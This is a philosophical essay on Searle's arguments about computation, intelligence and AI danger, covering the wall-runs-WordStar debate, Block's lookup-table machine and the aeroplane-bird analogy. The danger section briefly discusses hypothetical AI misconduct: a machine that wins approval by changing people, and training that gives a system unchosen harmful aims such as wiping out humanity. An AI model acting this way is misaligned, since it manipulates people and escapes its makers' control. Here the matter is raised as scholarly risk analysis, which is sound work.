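Something is observer-relative if it exists only because observers treat a thing in a certain way, as with money. In Searle's example, a rock shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one. The rock's mass, by contrast, doesn't depend on any observer.

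Searle argued that being a computer, like being a chair, depends on how people treat an object. Turing defined computation by operations on symbols such as 0 and 1, but anyone who opens a computer will find only voltages. An engineer may decide that 4 volts counts as 0 and 7 volts as 1, and could as easily have built the machine from cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor can't be made from pigeons because it has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer needs only states that someone can treat as symbols.

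Searle's first conclusion was that anything complicated enough runs any program, which went further than his remark that even a pen is trivially a computer. He wrote that the countless movements of the molecules in the wall behind him include a pattern that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, so the wall is running WordStar. By the same reasoning, he thought a big enough wall would also be running whatever program the brain runs. His second and more important conclusion was that syntax "is not intrinsic to physics". He therefore thought that "The brain is a digital computer" was not even false, because it had no clear sense. In The New York Review of Books, he was a little more cautious and allowed that someone might yet give it a clear sense.

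Searle later argued that nothing physical is intrinsically a symbol. This argument is separate from the Chinese Room, which was meant to show that symbols have no intrinsic meaning.

### What a program requires of a wall

Searle didn't explain how to find WordStar in a wall, but Putnam had published a detailed argument for a similar claim in 1988. Chalmers examined it at length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). For example, outside radiation keeps changing a rock, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can call its states in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇ and match them to a simple program that alternates between two states, A and B. If A corresponds to "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B corresponds to "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires.

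Chalmers objected that a rock that happens to go through these states is not running the program. A program also fixes what would happen in circumstances that don't arise. If f is the mapping from physical states to the program's states, then for every step P → Q in the program,

if the system were in a state p with f(p) = P, it would go into a state q with f(q) = Q.

The rock fails this test because, if a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that corresponds to nothing in the program.

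Block made the same point with one of a computer's simplest parts, the exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If we label two features of the wall 0 and 1, and label a feature it has a moment later 1, the wall seems to have given the right answer. But if the second input had been 0, a real gate would have given 0, and we have no reason to think the wall would have done the same. According to the encyclopedia, Haugeland added that a computer must be able to write its symbols and read them back reliably, which nothing in the wall does. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, an online essay, rejects the arguments named in its title on grounds of computational complexity, the amount of work a computation takes. To type a letter on Searle's wall, you would already have to know what WordStar would do at each keystroke, so you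 would have no use for the wall.

The requirement is not quite strict enough. Chalmers showed that any object meets it if it contains a clock, which moves through its states whatever happens outside, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. The clock makes the steps reliable, and the dial's other settings can stand for states that never occurred. Such an object implements every program that takes no input and whose states have no parts.

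Chalmers therefore required the states to have separate parts that affect one another, as neurons do. This makes a false implementation almost impossible, because each part would have to keep a record of what all the others had done. With only three parts, the object would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admitted that such objects would still wrongly count as computers under his definition, and he left fixing this for later.

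In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied that what would have happened is irrelevant to consciousness. Maudlin had raised a similar worry. Suppose a computer is conscious while it answers a question, and a technician cuts a wire that would have carried a current only if the question had been different. The computer still goes through the same steps, though strictly it no longer runs the same program. It is hard to believe that cutting an idle wire could end its consciousness. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that running a program is enough for consciousness. It doesn't show that walls run WordStar, and Bishop defends only the weaker result that an ordinary physical system matches one run of a program for a limited time.

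### Whether computation still depends on an observer

Searle expected such objections. He said in 1990 that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that the deeper problem would remain because someone would still have to assign the symbols.

This is partly true. Take a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high counts as 1, the gate computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high counts as 0, the same gate computes "or", because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Block agreed that what a device computes is partly up to us, but not totally, since no labelling of this kind turns a rock into an exclusive-or gate. Chalmers accepted that one object can run several programs at once, and even that it might have several minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, sees such cases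 as a reason to doubt that the right computation is enough for a mind.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks that Searle was partly right but described his point badly. A chair that nobody ever sits on is still a chair, and a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone is watching, even though pumping is not a property in physics. In Preston's view, a machine computes because somebody once assigned 0 and 1 to its states. That assignment is a historical fact, like the central bank decision that makes a piece of paper money, so whether a laptop is a computer has an objective answer. Nobody made such an assignment for the brain, so calling it a computer would be extending the concept, not making a discovery.

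A computationalist can give up the word "computation" without losing much. Searle granted that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched the running of a text editor, and denied only that this would make it a computation. Chalmers claims that minds arise from patterns of cause and effect. If such a pattern can exist in the brain whatever anyone calls it, the argument about observers does not affect Chalmers's claim. The Chinese Room was supposed to settle whether a pattern of this kind is enough for a mind.

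The new argument may weaken the old one, which relied on computers having only syntax. If syntax is only our way of describing the machine, then the machine in itself has electricity moving in a very complicated causal pattern. The encyclopedia compares it to a toaster, which we could describe as a device that rewrites light squares as dark ones, or 0s as 1s. Nobody thinks this description raises a problem about how syntax could produce toast.

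## Whether intelligence requires those mental states

In 1980 Searle ended the abstract of his article by claiming that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". Ten years later he still cautioned that he had not tried to prove that computers can't think. By 2014 he was much bolder, writing that superintelligent computers would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and concluding that nobody need fear that they will rise up against us.

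### From understanding to intelligence

The bolder claim comes from *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review in The New York Review of Books of two books published the same year. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy humanity. In *The 4th Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that information technology is changing how people understand themselves.

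Between 1980 and 2014, Searle added to the Chinese Room the ideas that computation is observer-relative and that only something at least potentially conscious can have intrinsic intentionality. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes an example from his 2014 review that relies on both ideas. Searle argued that when he adds 2 and 2 to get 4, his computation is real whatever anyone else thinks, but when his pocket calculator does the same sum, there are only electrical changes that people interpret as addition. He saw "no psychological reality at all" in those changes.

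The argument of the review goes roughly as follows:

1. Something literally has intelligence or motives only if it has mental states that don't depend on an observer.
2. Only something capable of consciousness has such states.
3. Computers are not capable of consciousness.
4. So computers literally have no intelligence and no motives.
5. A machine that set out on its own to destroy us would need a real motive.
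6. So superintelligent computers could not set out on their own to destroy us.

Searle accepted that computers could be dangerous. He could easily imagine someone programming robots to kill every human being in sight, but the motive would be the programmer's.

The Chinese Room doesn't establish the third premise. At most it shows that a program doesn't guarantee a mind, and a computer might have one for some other reason. Searle supported the premise partly by comparing a person to the spell-checker on a laptop. A commenter replying to Forumite (2022), in *Searle vs Bostrom*, pointed out that we can learn little about computers in general from this comparison. A spell-checker is a very simple program, so using it to judge what computers can do is like using a sea sponge to judge what animals can do.

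Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, defends the premise differently. He divides the work of a nervous system into two jobs, processing data and producing consciousness, and argues that engineers have built machines only for the first. He asks people who expect consciousness to emerge from sufficiently complex processing why a mouse can feel fear and his MacBook can't. He sensibly puts the burden of proof on them, but he assumes that the laptop's processing is at least as advanced as the mouse's, when in 2014 no computer could have controlled a mouse's body well enough to flee a cat through a hedge.

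Even if computers aren't conscious, we can conclude that they lack intelligence only if the first premise is also true. Searle treated that premise almost as a matter of definition, so it helps to test it under different definitions of intelligence.

### What Searle conceded about behaviour

In the review, Searle asked why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and answered that "for many purposes it is enough". If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he wrote, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?"

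Elsewhere in the review, Searle denied that a computer can literally play chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to Searle, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess, that he had opened with a certain pawn, and that a knight was threatening his queen. In his view, Deep Blue wasn't playing chess because it was conscious of nothing.

The two passages are consistent if "win at chess" is shorthand for producing moves that people count as winning. But then Searle concedes a lot, because a machine with no intelligence in his sense can still be a strong opponent, land a plane safely or make a correct diagnosis. He made an exception for malice, arguing that a worry about a machine wishing us harm requires the wish to be real, and that a machine without consciousness can't have a real wish.

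### Intelligence as behaviour

Bostrom did not say that a superintelligence would be conscious. Wilks (2019), a Gresham College lecture by an AI researcher, quotes Bostrom's preliminary definition, which is based on performance and covers intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many fields. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, adds that Bostrom called the definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that, contrary to Searle, a machine could have true intentionality, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

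Chalmers had made the same move more explicitly in *The Singularity*, a 2010 paper about an argument that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artificial intelligence sets it out, the argument is short:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines as intelligent as the people who create them.
2. If there is AI, it will create AI+, which is more intelligent than people.
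3. If there is AI+, it will create AI++, which is superintelligent.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers expected followers of Searle and Block to object to the first step of his argument on the grounds that a machine might behave like a person without understanding. He disagreed, but he didn't want the argument to depend on his own view of the mind. He therefore stipulated that, for the argument's purposes, "intelligence is to be measured wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions", and he counted only a system's physical outputs as behaviour.

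The second step is then only the claim that a machine that designs as well as a human engineer will produce a machine that designs better. This requires no understanding. The step may still be false. According to the encyclopedia, neither Good nor Chalmers explains rigorously what it means for one class of machines to create a more powerful class. But this objection is about what machines can do, and Searle's premises don't bear on it.

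The first premise of the 2014 argument is false on Chalmers's definition of intelligence. Searle could answer that Chalmers has changed the subject, and in a sense he has, openly. A stipulated definition can't be mistaken, but it can pick out something that nobody has reason to care about. Chalmers thought his mattered because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent". Bostrom's book is about such a transformation, so it should be judged by the behavioural definition.

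It doesn't follow that the definition captures what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and Block had a good argument that it does not.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine for passing the Turing test. Its programmers make a table of everything a judge might type first, with one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the judge might type next, and continue until the table covers conversations as long as the test allows. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask each time what a particular aunt would say. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

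The machine would do as well as the aunt. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the people who wrote them.

A rough estimate shows how big the table would be. Suppose that each of the judge's remarks is ten words long and that, at each word, there are on average ten sensible ways to go on. That makes 10¹⁰ possible remarks. The machine's own replies don't add to the number of possibilities, because it has only one reply to each sequence of remarks. The table therefore needs:

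| Number of remarks by the judge | Replies needed for the last remark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ |

A table for a conversation of five remarks, which take a minute or two to type, would need about as many entries as the Earth has atoms, roughly 10⁵⁰. A table for eight remarks would need about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. These estimates are low, because a table would need many more entries to handle a judge who typed nonsense.

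A definition of intelligence is meant to explain what intelligence is, so one imaginable exception like Block's machine counts against it, although some critics consider the machine irrelevant because nobody will build it. Searle likewise needed only one possible person who could run the program without understanding Chinese. A behaviourist could add that an intelligent system must be small enough to fit inside the real world. But size matters only because a small system can't store every answer and has to work some of them out. The revised definition is therefore partly about how a system produces its behaviour, as Block wanted.

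Block's example is awkward for Chalmers's definition, but it gives Searle only limited help. The table is unintelligent because it produces its answers without ever drawing a conclusion or using one piece of knowledge in two places. A machine could do both without being conscious. If intelligence is the right kind of internal processing, then to prove the first premise Searle would still have to show that this kind of processing is always conscious.

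The example also helps separate two complaints about the Chinese Room. The encyclopedia's entry describes Searle's rule book as a lookup table. If it were one, the room would lack intelligence for Block's reason, and a better program would fix that. But Searle meant his argument to apply to every program, including those that compute their answers rather than look them up.

Language models are not tables of this kind. A model with 1.7 billion weights can respond to far more than 10⁵⁰ different conversations, so it must compute most of its replies from something more compact than a table. The people who study its internal workings will have to judge whether this computation deserves to be called intelligent. Experiments on Othello-GPT found both an internal record of the board and some shallow shortcuts, which suggests that the answer may differ from one task to the next.

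### Intelligence as a quantity

Researchers who build AI systems often want a number. The best-known formal proposal is from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum is over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent π can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

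Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores 0.8 ÷ 8 + 0.2 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.106. A specialist that earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other scores 0.4 ÷ 8 + 1 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.081, so the first agent is more intelligent by this measure. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Researchers have to use a selection of tasks instead.

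The formula does not measure what goes on inside the agent. A large enough table of the right actions would score as high as a thinker who worked them out. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) avoids this by measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its designers built into it and how much experience it has had. Block's table would score close to zero because everything it can do was built in. A child who learns a card game from three hands would score well. Chollet's measure therefore matches Block's judgment of the table without taking consciousness into account.

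Searle would say that such scores are observer-relative, because people decide what counts as a reward or a skill. They do, but how well the machine then performs isn't up to them. Floridi made a similar point about information in his letter answering the review, which The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's reply. Whether something is food depends on the organism as well as the substance, yet sand is never food for us, whatever anyone thinks. Searle answered that information in books and computers exists only through conscious minds. That may be right about information, but a chess rating depends on the results of games, whatever spectators think of the player.

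### Danger without motives

None of these definitions of intelligence requires consciousness. Searle could accept any of them and still rely on the fifth premise, that a machine which set out to destroy us would need a real motive. His critics attacked this premise, which is about danger, more than any other.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). He argued that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. Google had already worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, even though nobody thought the cars were malicious. Hibbard expected much greater danger from computers that ran the world economy or served as everyone's companions. Among other things, he worried that a machine built to win people's approval might do so by changing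 the people, if that was easier than earning it.

Hibbard also objected to Searle's statement that inner processes are what matter and that, if they are wrong, the resulting behaviour "is irrelevant". This objection was a little unfair, because Searle was describing a project to build an artificial brain, and someone who wants to create a real mind has failed if the result only acts like one. Hibbard's point does hold for someone dealing with the machine.

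In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström grants everything Searle claimed in 1980 for the sake of argument. He argues that a computer that copies the outward behaviour of a human brain but has no real desires must still contain structures that function as desires do. He calls these "z-desires", where the z stands for "zombie". A person can form a new desire to see Manchester United win the league, so the copy can form a new z-desire for the same thing. A person can also form a desire to wipe out humanity, so the copy can form that z-desire too.

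Häggström's more ordinary example is a chess program that adjusts itself by playing against its own earlier versions. It may come to give a high value to positions with both rooks on the c-file, and begin moving its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Knowing that the program only z-wants the rooks there doesn't help its opponent. Searle had contrasted robots that someone programs to kill with machines that act "all by themselves". A program that forms new aims during training falls between the two, because its makers set the process going but neither chose the aim nor foresaw it.

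MIRI gives a real example of software causing harm without malice. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm 440 million dollars. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how a machine might do harm by pursuing exactly the goal it was given. If the goal covers only some of the things that matter, the machine may push the others to extremes. For example, a machine told only to produce as much steel as possible may use a whole river for cooling.

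Searle might reply that none of these machines *sets out* to harm anyone, and strictly speaking, his conclusion does stand. But a falling tree can also hurt people without setting out to. Searle used his conclusion to argue that superintelligent computers killing us by themselves "is not a real danger", and that argument also requires that machines without motives can't do great harm unless someone tells them to.

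### Bringsjord and Pietarinen

Selmer Bringsjord is fairly sympathetic to Searle, but he also raises this objection in the encyclopedia's entry on artificial intelligence, written with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu. They write that Searle could look at AI's successes and still be "well within his philosophical rights" in finding no understanding there, but they reject his reassurance. Most AI engineers, they say, are content to build machines that map perceptions to actions, with formal stand-ins for desires. An autonomous weapon that "decides" to kill is no less deadly for lacking a mind. They add that if an AI can play chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it can play the game of war, and that its lack of consciousness will be little comfort to the losers.

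*What Your Computer Still Can't Know*, by the philosopher Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, defends Searle's criticism of Bostrom and Floridi against Bringsjord's attempt to refute it. Pietarinen argues that a Turing machine can't compute "consequential information" unless someone observes its output. He holds that information is a property of signs, and that signs need minds to interpret them. In his view, Bostrom and Floridi both tacitly assume that meaning is the same whoever interprets it.

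This may well count against Floridi, for whom information is close to the basis of everything, but it less clearly answers Bringsjord. A computer that controls a dam can open the gates while the operators are asleep. Perhaps the signal contains no information until somebody reads the log, but the water still floods the valley. To defend Searle's reassurance, Pietarinen would have to show that outputs nobody interprets have no effects, which is impossible to show with a theory of signs.

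### A proof and nobody to understand it

Chess and trading are narrow activities that are easy to think of as elaborate calculation. Original mathematics is a harder case for Searle because people have long regarded it as one of the clearest signs of intelligence.

On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is about operations that move the points of a space. When a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane, so the axis and the plane are "invariant" under the spin. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operation (a bounded linear operator) on a certain kind of space with infinitely many dimensions (a separable complex Hilbert space) leaves some smaller part of the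 space invariant in this way. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operation that doesn't. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Even if Searle is right and nothing in the machine understood the proof, the theorem is still true, and the proof is still new. Mathematicians can read it, learn from it and use it. The proof checkers presumably understood nothing either, and nobody trusts their results less because of that.

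A mathematician who finds a counterexample usually sees why it works, and may be delighted or suspicious. On Searle's view, no one had any such understanding or feeling about this proof until the first human reader followed the argument. The signature on the paper would also lack its normal meaning, which is that the signer believes the result and will answer for it. If an error had turned up, the people at Anthropic would have had to answer for it.

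Searle could describe the case as he described the calculator. On that account, the machine went through electrical changes, people interpreted the output as a proof, and so people did the mathematics with the machine as their tool. The account can hold even though they didn't know the result beforehand, since people also use calculators to find products they don't know. But someone who uses a calculator relies on a method of multiplication that people already had, whereas here the machine supplied the idea as well. Searle can deny that the idea was anybody's until a person grasped it, but then the first person to read and understand the proof would get credit for discovering it, which is strange.

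On Chalmers's stipulation, producing the proof was intelligent behaviour, and no further question remains. On a quantitative definition, the proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence about anything else.

Block's view requires looking at how the machine found the proof. It can't have looked the proof up in a table like Block's, because whoever filled in the entry would have had to solve the problem first, and nobody had. A computer could in principle use another unintelligent method, testing every possible text of the paper's length until it found a correct proof. But if the paper has about 2,000 words, with ten plausible choices for each, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to test. The machine must have had some way of ignoring nearly all of them, and knowing what to ignore is much of what people admire in a good mathematician. This is good evidence of intelligence in Block's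 sense, but it doesn't show whether the machine experienced anything during the search.

### Which disagreements are about a word

If Searle and Chalmers agreed on everything a machine will ever do, on what happens inside it, and on whether it is conscious, they could still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. No discovery would settle that disagreement, because it would be about a word. New Savanna makes this complaint about the whole review, calling its main argument a "semantic quibble" and asking who would care what we call a machine that argues with us about whether it is intelligent.

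An older exchange about calculators shows how such an argument goes. In 1991 Hauser, who doubted that the man in the room could be sure he knew no Chinese, argued that calculating is thinking, that pocket calculators calculate, and that they therefore think. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) includes his essay and comments by Rapaport, who denies that mere calculating is thinking. Searle would accept that calculating is thinking when a person does it, but deny that the calculator calculates. All three know how a calculator works and expect it to show the same digits.

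In his letter, Floridi accepts Searle's use of the word "intelligence". He says that digital systems can't think or know, and that machines now outperform us at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". He still thinks the pressing question is what they can achieve. Searle's opponents can therefore concede the word without giving up much, so long as Searle doesn't go on to draw conclusions about what machines will do.

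Mental vocabulary does have some effect on how people treat machines. The communication scholar Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), accepted that computers have no psychological reality but was still worried because people already treat them as if they had beliefs and desires. Someone who takes a program's "I recommend" for a colleague's advice may trust it more than its record deserves. Searle's strict vocabulary is a reasonable precaution against such misplaced trust.

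Other parts of the dispute are about facts. One is whether training can give a machine harmful aims that nobody chose, which engineers can investigate without settling what a desire is. Another is whether some abilities require consciousness. MIRI admits that we can't rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness does for us. If it were true, Searle would be right that unconscious machines lack something important, and this would limit what they could do. The 2026 proof implies that either finding original mathematics doesn't require consciousness or the machine that found it was conscious. Searle would have chosen the first.

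Whether any machine is conscious is also a question of fact, though no one yet knows how to answer it. MIRI thinks the answer may hardly matter for predicting what a machine will do, and compares machines to bears. Campers can keep their food out of a bear's reach without knowing whether the bear is conscious, but the answer matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it.

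## The argument from aeroplanes and birds

Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings. Several of Searle's critics think that a machine could similarly be intelligent without having a mind like ours. The comparison is older than the Chinese Room, and Yazdani and Whitby (1987) used it to answer Searle in *Artificial Intelligence: building birds out of beer cans*.

### Birds made of beer cans

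The beer cans come from the windmill-powered computer that Searle described in his 1984 Reith Lectures. If strong AI were true, he said, even that machine would have thoughts and feelings once it ran the right program, and he expected his listeners to find this preposterous. A bird made of beer cans sounds preposterous too, even though engineers had long been building aircraft from much the same material. Many beer cans are aluminium, as were most airliners of the 1980s.

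The paper appeared in an issue of the journal *Robotica* on AI. In *Editorial for special A.I. issue*, the issue's editor, Andrew, wrote that one of the paper's aims was clearly to reply to Searle, and called its subtitle "rather whimsical". Andrew expected Searle to count him as a supporter of strong AI too, because he thought AI programs corresponded to some aspects of biological thought, though only to a minute fraction of it.

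Yazdani and Whitby proposed defining AI by analogy with aerodynamics, as a science that looks for general laws of intelligence in people and machines alike. Set out in premises, the argument against Searle runs:

1. Aeroplanes really fly, although they have no feathers and don't flap.
2. They can do so because a single aerodynamics covers birds and aeroplanes, and it requires neither feathers nor flapping.
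3. Intelligence is like flight in this respect: general laws cover it, and they don't require human mental states.
4. So a machine can be intelligent without human mental states.

The argument is about artificial flight, which is real flight by a machine. A flight simulator raises a separate question because it never leaves the ground.

The claim about aerodynamics is easy to support. The lift on a wing is

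L = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the wing's speed through it, S is the wing's area, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Suppose that C is 0.55. An albatross with 0.6 square metres of wing, gliding at 20 metres per second near sea level (ρ = 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), gets a lift of about 79 newtons. That is enough to hold up 8 kilograms, a normal weight for an albatross. An airliner with 500 square metres of wing, travelling at 250 metres per second through the thin air at cruising height (ρ = 0.4), gets about 3.4 million newtons, enough to hold up 350 tonnes. The formula has no term for feathers or metal.

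The argument concludes that a machine can be intelligent without human mental states, which does not contradict Searle. He claimed that intelligence requires mental states of some kind, not specifically human ones, and he credited dogs with minds. To contradict him, the argument would have to conclude that a machine can be intelligent without any mental states.

The third premise must then be that mental states are to intelligence as feathers are to flight. Searle would say that they are more like lift, which aeroplanes need even though they don't need feathers. We can't use the history of aviation to decide which comparison is right, because the answer depends on what intelligence is.

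### Other uses of the analogy

In his 1960 paper "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared machine intelligence to flight. He proposed that intelligence is a continuum of abilities with many dimensions, not something that a thing either has or lacks. Flight also involves different abilities. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean and a wren can land on a twig, so it would be pointless to ask which is the better flyer overall.

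The idea that understanding comes in degrees doesn't by itself answer Searle. He accepted it and still said that he understood no Chinese at all, just as a brick can't fly at all even though some things fly better than others.

Patrick Hayes, who took part in the 1992 email debate about the Chinese Room, later used the analogy against the Turing test. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), he and Ford imagined a Turing test for flight, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a bird to someone who can see only how it flies. They wrote that no aircraft would pass. A program that passed the real Turing test would have to hide its inhuman talents, for instance by pretending to be slow at arithmetic, which they compared to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

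According to Hayes and Ford, inventors spent centuries trying to make artificial birds, and as late as about 1900 the United States issued a patent for a feathered flying suit. They thought progress came when people stopped imitating nature. The Wright brothers took problems such as lift, engine weight and steering one at a time, and used devices that no bird has, such as a launching catapult. People could recognise an aerofoil in a gull's wing only after engineers had learned what an aerofoil does from experiments with artificial wings. Hayes and Ford compared the psychology of thinking to the study of birds and AI to aeronautical engineering, and thought computer science would supply the equivalent of aerodynamics.

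Hayes and Ford also suggested a source for Searle's view. To win Turing's game, a player has to think constantly about the impression he is making, so the computer's task is to simulate a woman, not to be one. They thought this led naturally to the idea that AI programs can only simulate thinking. This may explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't answer Searle's argument, which also covers programs not written to play the game.

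Two years later, Whitby (1997) returned to the analogy in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*. He pointed out that some uses of artificial flight have no counterpart in nature, such as controlling a spacecraft as it re-enters the atmosphere. He expected the most useful applications of AI to be equally unlike anything people do with their own intelligence, and thought that researchers who imitated people were making intellectual statues instead of the intellectual tools the world needed.

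"Artificial Flight and Other Myths", a parody that Boing Boing quotes at length, is written in the voice of a learned bird who defines true flight as "powered, feathered locomotion" by means of flapping wings, which excludes bats and insects. The bird says that artificial flight has got no further than gliding, and that Strong A.F. will have to wait for a machine that passes the Tern Test, devised by the pioneer Alan Tern, by convincing an average bird that it is a bird. The parody effectively mocks anyone who builds the peculiarities of one species into a definition. That criticism doesn't really apply to Searle, because he doesn't limit minds to one species.

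More recently, Banerjee (2025), a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* whether AI systems should think like humans. He notes that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, succeeded with strategies unlike those of human players, and suggests that insisting on human likeness could hold machines back. He also sees a drawback in giving it up, because people find it easier to check and trust reasoning that resembles their own. This is advice about how to build machines, so a reader could accept all of it and still agree with Searle about what machines understand.

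### How much the engineers owed to birds

Some researchers think the usual story about aviation is historically inaccurate. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, answer the saying that engineers don't study birds to build better planes by pointing out that the pioneers did, and that some engineers still do. Whitby had admitted that Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, studied birds. George (2017), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, finds it ironic that people cite the aeroplane's motionless wings as a reason to ignore biology, since the idea that flying doesn't require flapping came from watching eagles soar.

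Zador and colleagues also think the analogy fails because the two fields have different goals. Nobody in aeronautics is trying to match birds, whereas a major aim of AI is to match or exceed human intelligence. If engineers wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch, they would do well to study birds. In 2021 engineers at Stanford University demonstrated a drone that can land on a branch, with legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's.

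Language models also fit the usual story badly. Hayes and Ford thought that human conversation might always be beyond computers, and Whitby doubted that anyone would find much use for a machine that could pass the Turing test. Conversation is now one of the things computers do best. They learned it by imitating what people write, though not how their brains produce it. A comparable aircraft would have learned to fly from millions of recordings of birds, without being told what to use for wings.

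These objections concern a lesson about method. They don't affect the argument against Searle, because an aeroplane would still be flying even if its designers had copied every part of it from a bird.

### Whether anyone can see a machine think

The philosopher Robert Sokolowski raised a more serious difficulty in *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (1988) by distinguishing two senses of "artificial". Artificial flowers are only paper imitations of flowers, but artificial light is real light that people can read by. Sokolowski thought that critics of AI understand "artificial intelligence" in the first sense and its supporters in the second. Supporters would say that a machine's thinking may differ from ours, as an aeroplane's flight differs from a bird's, and still be thinking.

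Sokolowski wrote that nobody has to prove that artificial light illuminates or that aeroplanes fly, because we can see that they do. Thinking is harder to see. Even with another person, we can't always tell whether she is speaking thoughtfully or reciting by rote. A test such as Turing's gives us only a partial view, like a telephone conversation, so a machine may only appear to think, as paper flowers look real from a certain angle.

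One objection to the argument is that it assumes intelligence, like flight, can be judged by results. Searle holds that understanding is an inner state and that behaviour is at best evidence of it. Anyone who agrees with him will reject the comparison with flight, so the argument can't persuade people who don't already measure intelligence by results.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that different mechanisms can produce similar outcomes. Birds and jets both fly, for example, and honest students and cheats both get good grades. Passengers don't mind that a jet flies differently from a bird, because they only want to arrive, but an examiner minds cheating because a grade is meant to show what the student knows. Similarly, how a machine produces its answers matters if we want them as evidence of understanding, but not if we want them for their own sake.

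The best reply is that many results of intelligence can be checked publicly, as flight can. A valid proof is a proof whoever or whatever wrote it, whereas a paper flower only looks like a flower. If a machine's proof passes every check, it is not a mere imitation, and if nobody had found it before, the machine can't have copied it. The proof about invariant subspaces therefore shows a real ability, as a flight across the Channel does. It doesn't show that the machine understood what it had proved, which was Searle's question.

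Sokolowski leaned towards the comparison with light. He argued that writing already lets thought work without a thinker present. For example, travellers can learn from a neon "Hotel" sign where to find a room while its owner is asleep. He thought that if AI carries this further, it may be a real substitute for some kinds of thinking. Searle could accept the example because a sign has derived intentionality, which he would say is the only kind a computer's output has.

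### The missing aerodynamics

Yazdani and Whitby's analogy also requires general laws of intelligence. Whitby wrote in 1997 that AI needed an account of intelligence that did not refer directly to humans or machines, just as aerodynamics does not refer directly to birds or aeroplanes. He named only one feature on which such accounts seemed to agree, the ability to form clear goals.

Nearly thirty years later there is still no accepted theory of this kind. Hayes and Ford's candidate was the theory of computation, but that theory covers every program, including SAM and a spell-checker, so it can't by itself explain what makes some programs intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula measures how well an agent achieves its goals but doesn't explain how any agent achieves them well. Researchers can predict fairly well how a language model's errors will decline as they add text and computing power,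 but these regularities describe one family of machines and don't apply to animals such as crows.

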